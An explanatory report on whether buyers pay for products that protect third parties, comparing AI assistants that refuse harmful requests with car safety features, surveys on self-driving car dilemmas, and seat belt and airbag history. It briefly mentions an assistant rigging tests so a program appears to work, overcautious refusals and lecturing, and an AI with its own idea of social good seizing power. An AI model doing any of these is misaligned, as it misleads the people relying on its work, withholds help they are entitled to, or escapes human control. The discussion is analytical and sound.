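# Will buyers pay for AI that protects other people over its user?

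## Why might buyers not pay to protect other people?

Most safety features protect the person who buys them. Economists expect markets to supply too few of the features that protect other people, because the buyer is not the one who gets hurt without them. AI developers now face a version of this problem, since some AI systems refuse, limit or question users' requests in order to protect people outside the conversation. Buyers might reward such systems or switch to ones that comply more readily. The closest thing to a track record comes from the car industry, where manufacturers and regulators have dealt with the problem for decades.

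When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's head often strikes the bonnet. A bonnet that gives way, with some empty space between it and the engine, does less damage to the skull than a stiff one. The driver pays for this design but gets nothing from it, because it protects a stranger he will probably never hit.

A salesman at a boiler firm might ask the firm's AI assistant to write to a customer that the warranty covers a certain fault, which he knows it doesn't. The assistant tells him it won't. The customer is better off but never finds out. The salesman loses a few minutes and possibly a sale, and his firm is paying for the assistant.

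### Who pays, who uses and who gets hurt

The pedestrian and the boiler customer are both what economists call third parties, people affected by a product they neither bought nor use. For the boiler customer, that product is the AI, not the boiler. The buyer pays for the product and the user operates it. With a family car, they are often the same person. With a delivery van or an office AI subscription, the buyer is a company and the users are its staff, who may want quite different things from the product than the company does.

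An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in its price. The extra danger from a stiff bonnet is an externality, because neither the carmaker nor the driver loses money from it at the time of sale. A restraint is anything a product does to limit its own user, such as capping speed, raising an alarm or refusing a request. An AI system's refusal to do what its user asks is therefore a restraint, but a soft bonnet isn't, so the two opening cases are less alike than they look. The buyer pays for the soft bonnet once and is never bothered by it again, whereas the refusal doesn't affect the salesman until he asks for something the AI won't do, and then it annoys him directly.

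Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for a feature, such as one that protects strangers. Researchers can estimate it from stated preferences, which are what people say in a survey that they value or would buy, or from revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices show. Economists tend to trust choices more, since people can say they would buy something without spending any money, but choices can mislead too. A driver who has never heard of soft bonnets won't ask for one, even if he cares about pedestrians.

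### Three kinds of feature

Some features protect the buyer, such as an airbag or an AI assistant that points out a bug its user hadn't noticed. Buyers benefit from these features themselves, so the seller only has to convince them that the features work.

Other features protect outsiders as a by-product of something the buyer wants anyway. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when the driver does not react to an obstacle, can save a pedestrian from injury and the driver from a crash. An assistant that admits it can't fix a program, instead of rigging the tests so that the program appears to work, helps both the programmer and whoever later relies on the software.

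The remaining features, including the soft bonnet and the refused letter, protect outsiders but leave the buyer worse off. The buyer may lose money, performance, convenience or a sale.

Whether a feature protects only other people or also the buyer depends on who is buying. If an AI assistant refuses to put a boiler salesman's lies in writing, he sees only a loss. The owner of his firm may be glad, because she would have to face an angry customer and perhaps a court over such lies. For her, the refusal protects both the firm and the customer. This is one reason to expect companies to behave differently from individuals, though it applies only where harm to outsiders also hurts the company.

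### Declining to buy, voting to require

In a hypothetical example, a feature adds $50 to the price of a car and cuts the expected harm to outsiders by $400. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so the $400 might be a one-in-ten-thousand chance of preventing an injury counted as a $4 million loss.

The buyer gives a stranger's loss 5% of the weight he would give his own, so preventing a $400 loss to a stranger is worth 0.05 × $400 = $20 to him. He won't pay $50 for the feature, even though society as a whole would gain $400 − $50 = $350. For conscience alone to change his mind, he would have to give strangers' losses more than 50/400, or 12.5%, of the weight he gives his own, which is two and a half times the current weight.

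But drivers are also pedestrians. Suppose half of the $400 benefit goes to other car buyers and half to people who never buy a car. The man's own purchase still doesn't make him safer, because the feature protects people his car hits. If a rule put the feature on every car, however, each car would give other buyers $200 of safety. Since there are as many buyers as cars, each buyer would receive an average of $200 of safety for $50. He would come out $150 ahead even if he cared nothing for strangers.

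The table shows how well off he is in each situation. It includes the $20 he feels his own purchase is worth, but not any pleasure he gets from other people's cars sparing strangers.

| | Nobody else has the feature | Everybody else has it |
|---|---|---|
| He declines | $0 | $200 |
| He buys | −$30 | $170 |

The buyer is $30 better off declining the feature, whatever other buyers do. But he is $170 better off if everyone has it, himself included, than if nobody does. When he shops, he controls only his own choice, so he is choosing between the rows of the table. In a vote on a mandate, a legal rule that every product of a kind must have a feature, he is choosing between everyone having it (top left) and nobody having it (bottom right). He can therefore decline the feature as a buyer and vote to make it compulsory without contradicting himself. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's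 dilemma.

The argument depends on the share of the benefit that buyers themselves receive. If that share is below one eighth (again 50/400), a wholly selfish buyer would vote against the rule. The share is probably well above that for pedestrian safety in a country where most adults drive. For AI, it must vary greatly with the harm. People who use assistants also receive letters that other people's assistants wrote, so a rule against helping with fraud would benefit many of them. But conscience would be buyers' only reason to support a rule that protected only people far away, who buy no AI and never meet its users.

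The same behaviour also has a less flattering explanation. Someone who tells a pollster he favours a mandate but doesn't buy the feature may be the man in the table, or he may just like to give the decent answer when he doesn't have to pay. Surveys on self-driving cars have this problem. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence of what people do once a rule is really coming and they will have to pay for it.

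### What developers publish

AI developers have started to write down how their models should treat people other than the user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what Anthropic wants from its model, Claude, distinguishes the people Claude acts for from those whose interests it should merely take into account. The first group consists of Anthropic, businesses that build products on Claude, and users, and the second is everyone else. If Claude negotiates for somebody, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. For cases where a client's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of others, the document compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but won't break the safety codes that protect other people.

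The constitution's honesty standards are very strict, but they cover only what Claude itself asserts. Whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else, as with the boiler letter, comes under harm avoidance. Claude has to weigh how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it would reach, whether Claude would be its direct cause, and what good the task might do. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive material or help people who set out to deceive, so Claude would very likely refuse the salesman. It should still write the same letter for a novelist who wanted it for a crooked character.

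The document also says that Claude should refuse openly, which a buyer would notice. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. Because Claude usually can't check who is asking, Askell and colleagues suggest that it imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and choose the best reply to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help. This is the clearest case of buyers losing out to protect other people, because the honest senders are denied help that they would not have misused.

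Anthropic knows that protecting other people can make Claude less useful to buyers. Its constitution for Claude lists many ways to be overcautious, including citing unlikely harms, piling on warnings and lecturing people who didn't ask for ethical guidance. It treats an unhelpful answer as a real loss that is only sometimes justified, and describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success.

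OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its equivalent document the Model Spec. The company reorganised it around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four values are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Model Spec addresses people other than the user mainly through harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

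Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protecting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users essentially unchanged. He also found that the rule on controlling side effects had dropped to a level that users can explicitly override. He regrets this change, though it may make little difference in practice.

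OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It argues that if models obeyed or disobeyed users according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everybody. For example, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

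Both companies want their models to refuse when the danger to others is grave. They differ on the many cases of lawful, moderate harm, where Anthropic asks its model to weigh the interests of outsiders and OpenAI favours the person giving the instructions more. Both also acknowledge that their models do not always behave as described, so the documents are better evidence of what the companies intend to sell than of what buyers get.

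### The "good citizen" proposal

In *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says models should do more than refuse to do harm. It wants them to have "proactive prosocial drives", meaning tendencies to benefit people other than the user, even if that makes them slightly less helpful. One of its examples is a human city planner who, while designing a housing development, raises the risk of flooding and proposes better drainage without being asked. Forethought argues that as AI systems take over more of the work of governments and companies, small habits of this kind would add up to an enormous effect.

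Forethought addresses two main objections. The first is that a company could present its own politics or interests as concern for the public. Forethought suggests sticking to uncontroversial drives and publishing them. The second objection is that an AI with ideas about the good of society might seize power to bring it about. Forethought prefers modest habits, such as flagging large risks, to any overall goal. It would rank these habits below the rules against deception and the rules that keep humans in control.

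In a passage on what counts as uncontroversial, Forethought describes a choice that closely resembles the table above. It imagines asking all users how they would want models to behave in every situation, including when someone else is the user. They might well choose models that gently steer everyone towards actions that leave people better off overall. That choice concerns the bottom right corner of the table, and each user could still prefer a more obedient model for themselves.

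Customers choose AI individually, so they may reject a system that would benefit society as a whole. A reader of the proposal to give AI systems prosocial drives raised this problem by asking what "should" meant in it. Even if society might do better with such systems, it doesn't follow that any one company should build them. If customers don't want these drives, the company is imposing its values on them, and they can switch to another provider, which leaves outsiders no better off. The reader suggested asking instead how to create the incentive, whether by shaping what consumers want, by law, or by taxes that vary with how prosocial a system is. The proposal's side replied that "should" expressed a norm for society to set, and agreed that it could be a bad idea for one company to act alone.

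That concession matters because Forethought also calls on the leading companies to uphold the norm despite competitive pressure to make AI that simply follows instructions. How far they could do so depends on how many customers would leave, and over which behaviors. Forethought regards the outcome as open, and competition may leave developers some freedom. A flood warning that takes ten seconds to read is unlikely to drive away many customers, but refusing to write a sales letter might. Forethought notes in an appendix that waiting is also risky, because such drives could be hard to add once users are accustomed to AI without them.

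A buyer who wants flood warnings can, of course, just ask for them. The people downstream can't, since it isn't their assistant. Several policy levers, or tools for changing what is sold or bought, could act on their behalf:

- Ratings: an independent body tests products and publishes how well they protect outsiders, so that buyers can see it and makers can boast of it.
- Purchasing rules: a government or a large company buys only products that have the feature.
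- Insurance: insurers charge less for products that injure fewer people. In the invented example, a discount worth more than $30 would win the buyer over.
- Taxes: the state charges more for products without the feature, or gives money back on products with it.
- Industry agreements: competing makers promise to fit the feature together, so that none of them loses customers by going first.
- Liability: courts make those responsible for a harm pay for it, which turns part of the outsider's $400 into their own expense.
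- Mandates: the law requires the feature on every product of its kind, and the buyer no longer has the choice of declining.

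## What do people say they want from cars, and what do they buy?

The buyer in the invented example declined a feature that protects strangers but would still have voted to make it compulsory. Psychologists have looked for people like him by asking about self-driving cars. Engineers have to decide in advance what such a car will do in a crash where somebody dies either way. They can program it to always protect its passengers, or to minimize deaths, which will occasionally mean killing its owner to save several pedestrians.

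### Six surveys about self-sacrificing cars

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked 1,928 Americans about crashes of this sort in six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited respondents on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them 25 cents each. The sample may therefore not represent the American public.

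In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could either run over ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its one passenger, and 76% thought swerving was more moral. They also rated the most moral way to program the cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved. Respondents seem to have cared about how many lives were saved, rather than believing that a car owes more to strangers than to its passenger.

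The third survey, of 259 people, added questions about buying. Respondents imagined themselves in the car with someone else, in some versions a family member. Even with a relative on board, they rated the morality of sacrificing the passengers to save pedestrians slightly above the midpoint of the scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them both and kill ten or twenty pedestrians.

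In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among three programs for a car: always swerve, never swerve, or pick at random. The program that always swerves, killing its passenger to save ten people, got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a program for other people's cars and 33 as one to buy. Someone with no preference would also give it about 33. The reaction to this program was much milder than to the family version.

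So far these people resemble the man in the table, who likes the feature on everyone else's car. Unlike him, they wouldn't vote for a mandate. In the fifth survey (376 people), respondents were more willing to have the law enforce the sacrifice for algorithms than for human drivers, but average support was below the midpoint of the 100-point scale in every version. It was highest for algorithms that saved ten people, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 46. In the sixth survey (393 people), respondents' median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

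Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the rule, though meant to save lives, could lead to more deaths by delaying self-driving cars. The rule would matter only in the rare crash that forces a choice, whereas a delay would leave human drivers at the wheel in all the other crashes too. They also warned that the gap between 59 and 21 reflected public feeling at the start of a new issue and might not last.

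The opposition to a rule is harder to explain than the reluctance to buy. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the eleven people in the crash has a ten-in-eleven chance of dying if the car stays on course and a one-in-eleven chance if it swerves. A selfish voter who reasoned this way would want the rule. Respondents may not have pictured themselves on the road in front of the car, or they may have done so and objected to something other than the odds, such as a government requiring a car to kill its owner.

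### Later surveys, some with prices

Some other studies have also found a gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy, but not all have. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* reports a significant difference between how participants thought cars should behave and which cars they intended to buy. In *Public Responses to Selfish and Utilitarian Self-Driving Vehicles*, Liu found that 580 participants were keener to use the self-protective car than the utilitarian one, but they judged the two cars' decisions equally right, so their preference didn't contradict their moral views.

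Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, got a different answer in Britain and Japan. They offered 186 British and 346 Japanese respondents a car that saves its occupants, one that saves pedestrians and one that saves the greater number. In Britain, 55% thought all cars should save the greater number, and 46% would choose such a car for themselves. In Japan, 55% wanted all cars to save pedestrians, and 57% wanted their own car to do so. Only 23% of the British and 16% of the Japanese respondents would have bought the car that saves its occupants.

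These preferences changed a lot when respondents imagined a young relative. If the relative would often ride in the car, 57% of the British and 40% of the Japanese chose to save the occupants. If the relative would often be on foot, half of the British and 74% of the Japanese chose to save pedestrians. The switch to saving pedestrians makes little sense as a buying decision, because a person's own car is a tiny part of the danger to a child in the family who is out walking. It makes more sense if respondents were saying how they would like cars in general to behave, so many of the buying preferences in these surveys may be closer to preferences about rules for all cars.

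Takaguchi and colleagues also attached prices. Each respondent made 36 choices between pairs of cars that cost £15,000, £19,000 or £23,000 and had different programs. From these choices the researchers estimated how much of a price rise each change of program was equivalent to:

| Change from a car that saves the greater number | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| To one that saves its occupants | like paying £3,170 more | like paying £6,470 more |
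| To one that saves pedestrians | like paying £10,700 more | like paying £4,180 less |

On average, people in both countries said they would pay thousands of pounds to avoid a car that puts them first. For the British, the sum is about a fifth of the price of the cheapest car. The £10,700 figure is open to doubt because the largest price difference anybody saw was £8,000, so the figure is an extrapolation from the statistical model. People also disagreed a lot, and 65 of the 186 British respondents preferred the car that saves its occupants.

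Like the Americans, these respondents became less willing to buy when one program was compulsory. In Britain, average willingness on a seven-point scale fell from 5.13 to 4.14 if every car had to save the greater number, and to 4.13 if every car had to save its occupants, so fear of being sacrificed can't be the whole explanation. Takaguchi and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that buyers want a choice, and they suggest that letting owners pick a setting would put the most self-driving cars on the road. But respondents gave the higher score before they were told anything about who might die, so some of the drop could come from having to think about it.

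In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 Korean respondents to choose between self-driving cars that differed in price, yearly accident probability, who was liable for accidents, whether the owner could personalise the algorithm, and whether the car protected the driver or the pedestrian. On average, whom the car protected had no significant effect on their choices. They preferred cars with a lower accident probability and cars whose manufacturer or software developer was liable. The average can hide opposing preferences, and men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes did lean towards protecting the driver. Still, the result suggests that earlier surveys somewhat exaggerated how much the dilemma matters to buyers, because they asked about little besides whom the car should save in a fatal accident.

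### Rare crashes and free answers

Crashes that force a choice between a passenger's life and a pedestrian's are extremely rare. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such crashes are vivid enough to influence buyers and politicians far out of proportion to their number. They may be right about how people react, but that vividness makes people's answers a poor guide to what protecting strangers is worth to a buyer. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of such a crash is one in ten million a year and the buyer values his own life at $10 million. The self-sacrificing program then costs him an expected $1 a year, which gives him little reason to give up a car he otherwise wants.

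Most of the ways a driver can put other people first involve much smaller sacrifices. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, in an abstract that Shipman (2025) reproduces, complain that researchers have concentrated on life-and-death dilemmas and left mundane traffic decisions underexplored. Some experiments at least replace certain death with a risk. USC Viterbi's *What might sheep and driverless cars have in common* (2021) describes experiments in which people chose how much risk to their own health to accept to protect pedestrians. They accepted more as the danger to the pedestrians grew, and some accepted a risk even when it was higher than the pedestrians' own. In one simulation, 30% were willing to take the risk, rising to 50% among people who learned that their peers had taken it. Jonathan Gratch, one of the researchers, cautions that people who see selfish peers also become more selfish.

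People have also chosen to sacrifice themselves for others in virtual reality. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants drove along a mountain road with a chasm in one lane and one or more people in the other. About half consistently drove off the cliff to save one person, and participants generally did so to save five or more. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) likewise reported a "surprisingly high willingness" to sacrifice oneself. These results are hard to interpret because a headset makes the crash feel more real than a questionnaire does, but participants can still behave well without risking their lives.

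### Asking people as pedestrians too

The wording of the American surveys has drawn the most detailed criticism. In a commentary with the same title as the original paper, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) pointed out that some of the scenarios place the respondent only inside the car. Car buyers are also pedestrians, and respondents who forget this notice how a self-protective car would protect them but overlook the danger that other people's self-protective cars might pose to them.

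In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik asked 300 people to imagine a car with one passenger heading for ten pedestrians. Participants divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve, killing the passenger, and one that would stay on course. Those who read "You are the sole passenger" put about £20,000 towards the car that would swerve. Those who read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians put about £40,000 towards it. When the passenger was a stranger called Sam and the text described only his position, people put about £30,000 towards it. A repeat with another 300 people, which left the stranger unnamed, found much the same pattern.

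Martin and colleagues conclude that the social dilemma disappears once people can see both sides. The size of the change shows how fragile the original result is. But telling people that they could be anyone in the crash leads them to answer as voters instead of buyers, and the man in the table gave different answers in those two roles. The experiment is better evidence that people would support a rule, if somebody explained it in these terms, than that they would pay for the feature unprompted.

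### Choosing behind a veil, or in advance

In veil-of-ignorance reasoning, a person decides what should happen without knowing which of the people affected he will be. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested whether this exercise changes the decisions people make afterwards without the veil. People who did the exercise first made choices that did more good overall in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy decision about self-driving cars and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including that people had merely anchored on their earlier answer or had got into the habit of calculating probabilities.

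Martin and colleagues object to the wording of this exercise as well. Participants were told to answer from pure self-interest, and that they had a one-in-ten chance of dying if the law made the car swerve and a nine-in-ten chance if it made the car stay. Anyone who wants to live would choose swerving, so that choice isn't evidence of concern for others. The objection is fair for the first step, but Huang and colleagues were interested in what people did afterwards, and the donation at least involved real money. Their self-driving car decision was about policy, so we can't learn from it whether anybody would buy differently.

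Timing seems to matter too. The Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019) describes computerised experiments in which Celso de Melo, Gratch and Stacy Marsella presented 1,225 volunteers with a conflict between their own interest and the group's. Volunteers who programmed a self-driving car in advance cooperated more than those who made each decision as they drove. Gratch had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people become more selfish when they act through human intermediaries. The team's explanation is that people give less weight to a small selfish gain when it isn't immediate. The effect also appeared in an abstract version of the game without cars.

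*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* supports this with a different game, in which a group must contribute enough to a common pot to avoid a shared loss. Groups succeeded more often when participants let an artificial agent play for them. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less.

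These findings suggest that, for the boiler firm, when a choice is made could matter as much as who makes it. An owner who sets rules for the firm's AI assistant in January, with no particular customer in mind, resembles the volunteers who programmed their cars, while a salesman working on a deal resembles the ones who were driving. The comparison is limited because the volunteers in de Melo's experiments were not choosing between products, and no competitor was offering them a more selfish one.

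### Paying for other people's road safety

Economists have studied for decades how much people would pay for slightly safer roads. They use the answers to calculate a value for each death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death among them.

Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, showed that whether to include what people would pay for each other's safety when valuing a safety measure depends on what they care about. Suppose a road scheme would cost every household £30 in tax, and your neighbour values his own extra safety at £25. If you care only about his safety, you would pay something towards the scheme for his sake. If you care about his overall wellbeing, as he judges it, the scheme leaves him £5 worse off, and your concern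 for him is a reason to oppose it. Concern of this second kind, which counts people's costs as well as their safety, adds nothing to the total value. Jones-Lee estimated that a society whose members care specifically about each other's safety should value preventing a death at 10 to 40% more than a purely selfish society would.

That premium is small, given that it covers people's concern for everyone else combined. Family and friends presumably account for most of it, so the share left for any one stranger must be close to zero, far below the 5% weight that the buyer in the invented example gave to a stranger's loss. But that buyer was thinking about people his own car might hit. Many people feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they could pay to prevent, and a general road-safety survey wouldn't measure that difference.

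Andersson and Lindberg (2009), in *Benevolence and the Value of Road Safety*, asked separate groups of Swedes about safety for themselves, their children, their household, their relatives and the public. The answers did not fit the assumption that people are purely selfish. Yet people in such surveys often offer less for a public measure than for a private device that reduces their own risk by the same amount, even though the public measure also protects others. Johannesson, Johansson and O'Conor (1996), who compared the two in *The Value of Private Safety Versus the Value of Public Safety*, suggested that kindness could be the reason, because people who care about their neighbours' overall welfare may hesitate to vote for a measure that would make those neighbours pay more than they want to.

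Less flattering explanations fit the same numbers. Respondents may doubt that the government would spend the money well, dislike taxes, or hope that somebody else will pay. These motives are difficult to distinguish in a survey, but each gives a person who cares about strangers some reason to answer "no" to a public scheme. The same may have happened when Bonnefon and colleagues asked about regulation. A low figure for public safety is therefore weak evidence of indifference. A high one doesn't show much generosity either, because the person paying is also a member of the public. Neither figure measures what a buyer would pay for a soft bonnet, which protects other people but not him.

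### What large vehicles do to other people

People answering these surveys don't spend any money, but people buying large vehicles spend a lot. Unlike a soft bonnet, which protects strangers, a large vehicle puts them at greater risk. In a collision, the heavier vehicle changes speed less, so its occupants suffer less and the people in the lighter one suffer more.

White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, used records of police-reported crashes to measure both effects. She compared how often people died or were seriously injured in crashes involving cars and in crashes involving light trucks, a US category that includes SUVs, pickups and minivans. She estimated that for every million light trucks that replaced cars, 34 to 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would die each year. For each fatal crash that occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least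 4.3 additional fatal crashes happened to others. People who choose trucks may drive differently from people who choose cars, so some of the harm could be due to the drivers rather than the vehicles. Her data also predate the industry's agreement to make large vehicles less dangerous to cars.

In *Pounds That Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) studied how vehicle weight affects deaths in collisions. They looked only at people who had already been in a collision, which largely avoids the problem that some drivers crash more often than others, and they held the weight of the victim's own vehicle constant. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) heavier raised the risk of death by 40 to 50%, and three statistical methods gave similar results. They estimated that accidents cost people other than the driver $136 billion a year in total, equivalent to a petrol tax of 97 cents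 a gallon. A driver who burns 480 gallons a year would pay about $466 in tax.

A vehicle's shape also affects the risk to pedestrians. A low bonnet tends to hit an adult's legs, while a tall one hits the chest or head. In *The Effect of Front-End Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*, Tyndall (2024) found that an extra 10 centimetres of front-end height went with a 22% higher risk that a pedestrian who was hit would die. He estimated that limiting the height to 1.25 metres would save about 500 American pedestrians a year. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that insurers fund, examined nearly 18,000 pedestrian crashes. They reported in 2023 that vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches (about a metre) high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian than low vehicles with sloping fronts. Both studies compare real crashes, and tall vehicles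 may differ from low ones in other ways, but the studies used separate data and both found that taller fronts went with a much higher risk of death.

### Did buyers choose size for safety?

So millions of people have paid extra for vehicles that put strangers in more danger. They may have done this to be safer themselves, trading other people's safety for their own, much as we would expect from the third American survey. Or they may have wanted room for children and a dog, in which case the danger to strangers was a side effect they may never have thought about.

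Li (2012), in *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice*, tried to separate self-protection from the other reasons Americans buy light trucks. He modeled what they bought and how much they valued their own protection, then estimated what they would have bought if the safety advantage of light trucks had played no part. He attributed about 12% of the new light trucks sold in 2006, and 204 deaths, to buyers seeking that advantage, and estimated that the other 88% would have sold anyway. The split depends on the model, since no one has observed the market without the safety advantage, but it would have to be very wrong for self-protection to be the main reason.

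Buyers also had plenty of reasons besides safety to choose large vehicles, which have more space and can tow a boat, and many people like to sit high up. American fuel-economy rules were also less strict for light trucks than for cars, which gave manufacturers a reason to design and advertise light trucks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2025 that for vehicles already heavier than average, additional weight did very little to protect the people inside but still increased the danger to people in other cars. Someone who buys one of the heaviest pickups believing that the extra weight protects him and endangers strangers is therefore mostly wrong about the protection.

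This limits what we can infer from sales figures about how much buyers care about other people. Li estimated that a light truck imposes $2,444 in accident costs on other people over its lifetime. A buyer who gives strangers' losses 5% of the weight of his own would count that as $122, while an unusually generous buyer who gives them half the weight would count it as $1,222. Someone who needs to tow a boat would easily pay more than either amount extra for a truck instead of a car, so both buyers could choose the same pickup. The price sticker also didn't list the $2,444.

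## How did safety features that protect the buyer spread?

Car buyers were slow to pay even for features that protected themselves, such as seat belts, so carmakers could hardly count on them to pay for features that protect strangers, such as soft bonnets. But this was mostly not because buyers didn't care about their own safety. Many didn't know what the features did or thought they were dangerous, and dealers made little effort to sell them.

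### Did Ford prove that safety doesn't sell?

In September 1955, Ford launched its 1956 models with a campaign about surviving crashes, which no carmaker had tried on that scale. Every car had stronger door latches, a deeply recessed steering wheel and a mirror less likely to scatter glass. A padded dashboard cost $16 extra, or $25 with lap belts, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation. Chevrolet, Ford's main rival, had restyled its cars and was advertising their horsepower. Chevrolet pulled ahead over the winter, and in March Ford went back to advertising style and performance.

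Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements. The sales figures only weakly support that conclusion. Ford sold 25.5% fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but the whole industry sold 26.6% fewer. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%, while General Motors (GM), which owned Chevrolet, stayed at 50.8%. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had saved about 200,000 sales in a bad year, but nobody can check that estimate. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* also finds little sign that the campaign drove customers away, and suggests that most of them ignored it.

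Ronan argues that safety sold well. Ford reported that 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, though another count puts belts at 11.2%. The company boasted that no option had ever caught on so fast, since only 25% of buyers had ordered automatic transmission in its first year and 4% power steering. But those options cost far more than $16. The belt figures may understate demand, because dealers ran short when Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. Across the industry, perhaps 5 to 7% of buyers of 1956 cars bought belts.

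It seems that safety didn't win customers from Chevrolet, but that a sizeable minority of buyers would pay a little for their own protection when a big company explained it to them. The campaign lasted only a few months, so we can't know from it how many more would have been persuaded in time.

### Fitting seat belts and wearing them

Nash, a smaller American carmaker, put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949. When it checked a year later, people had used only 1,000 of them, and customers were asking dealers to take them out. Many drivers believed they would be better off thrown clear of a crash, or that a belt would trap them in a burning car. Researchers at Cornell University found in 1954 that being thrown from the car more than doubled the risk of serious injury, and that only 0.2% of crashes that injured somebody involved a fire.

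Even buyers who wanted a seat belt had trouble choosing a good one. Consumers Union, a product-testing group, tried 39 brands in 1956, and two-thirds failed, including some that carmakers offered as options. The industry had no agreed standard, and buyers couldn't tell by looking which buckles would break.

Seat belts have been standard in American cars since 1968, under the first federal safety standards. But Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, reported that fewer than 20% of occupants used them, although studies had shown them to be highly effective. Price can't explain this, since the belts were already in the cars. Most belts took about two seconds to fasten, and that small nuisance on every trip, together with doubts about the benefit, was enough to put most people off.

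After drivers rebelled against a 1974 device that stopped the car from starting until they buckled up, regulators became wary of forcing protection on drivers. In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the US transport secretary, ordered carmakers to phase in either airbags or belts that fasten themselves, but said she would cancel the order if enough states made people wear ordinary belts. Carmakers therefore lobbied hard for belt laws, while insurers and safety groups worked to have the laws written so that they wouldn't count towards cancelling the order. The states passed many belt laws, and the order survived.

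*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of American airbag regulation, reports that in the first half of 1986, 39% of people in a survey of 19 cities wore seat belts, and 46% did in states with belt laws. By 2003 the national figure was 79%. It had passed 90% in California and Washington, which enforced their laws strictly, and in Canada, Australia and northern Europe. So people accepted having to buy belts long before they accepted wearing them every day, and belt use spread mainly where police enforced it.

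### Airbags before anybody wanted them

GM offered airbags on some large cars in the 1974 to 1976 model years. Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt* says the company expected to sell 100,000 of these cars. It sold barely 10,000 and gave up. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983), a government study of the failure, drew on interviews with dealers and consumers. It concluded that sellers would first have to address the fears and doubts that let people dismiss the airbag as poor value. Albaum adds that GM made no serious effort to promote it.

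Ford was the next American company to try, offering a driver's airbag on the 1986 Tempo and its twin, the Mercury Topaz, for more than $800. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety expected 5% of about 350,000 buyers, or 17,500 people, to choose it. By February 1987, Ford had sold 749. Customers had to order the car specially, and dealers didn't much like it. Mercedes-Benz sold out of its optional airbags in 1984 and had put them in all its models two years later, so wealthy buyers were more willing to buy them, or at least minded the price less.

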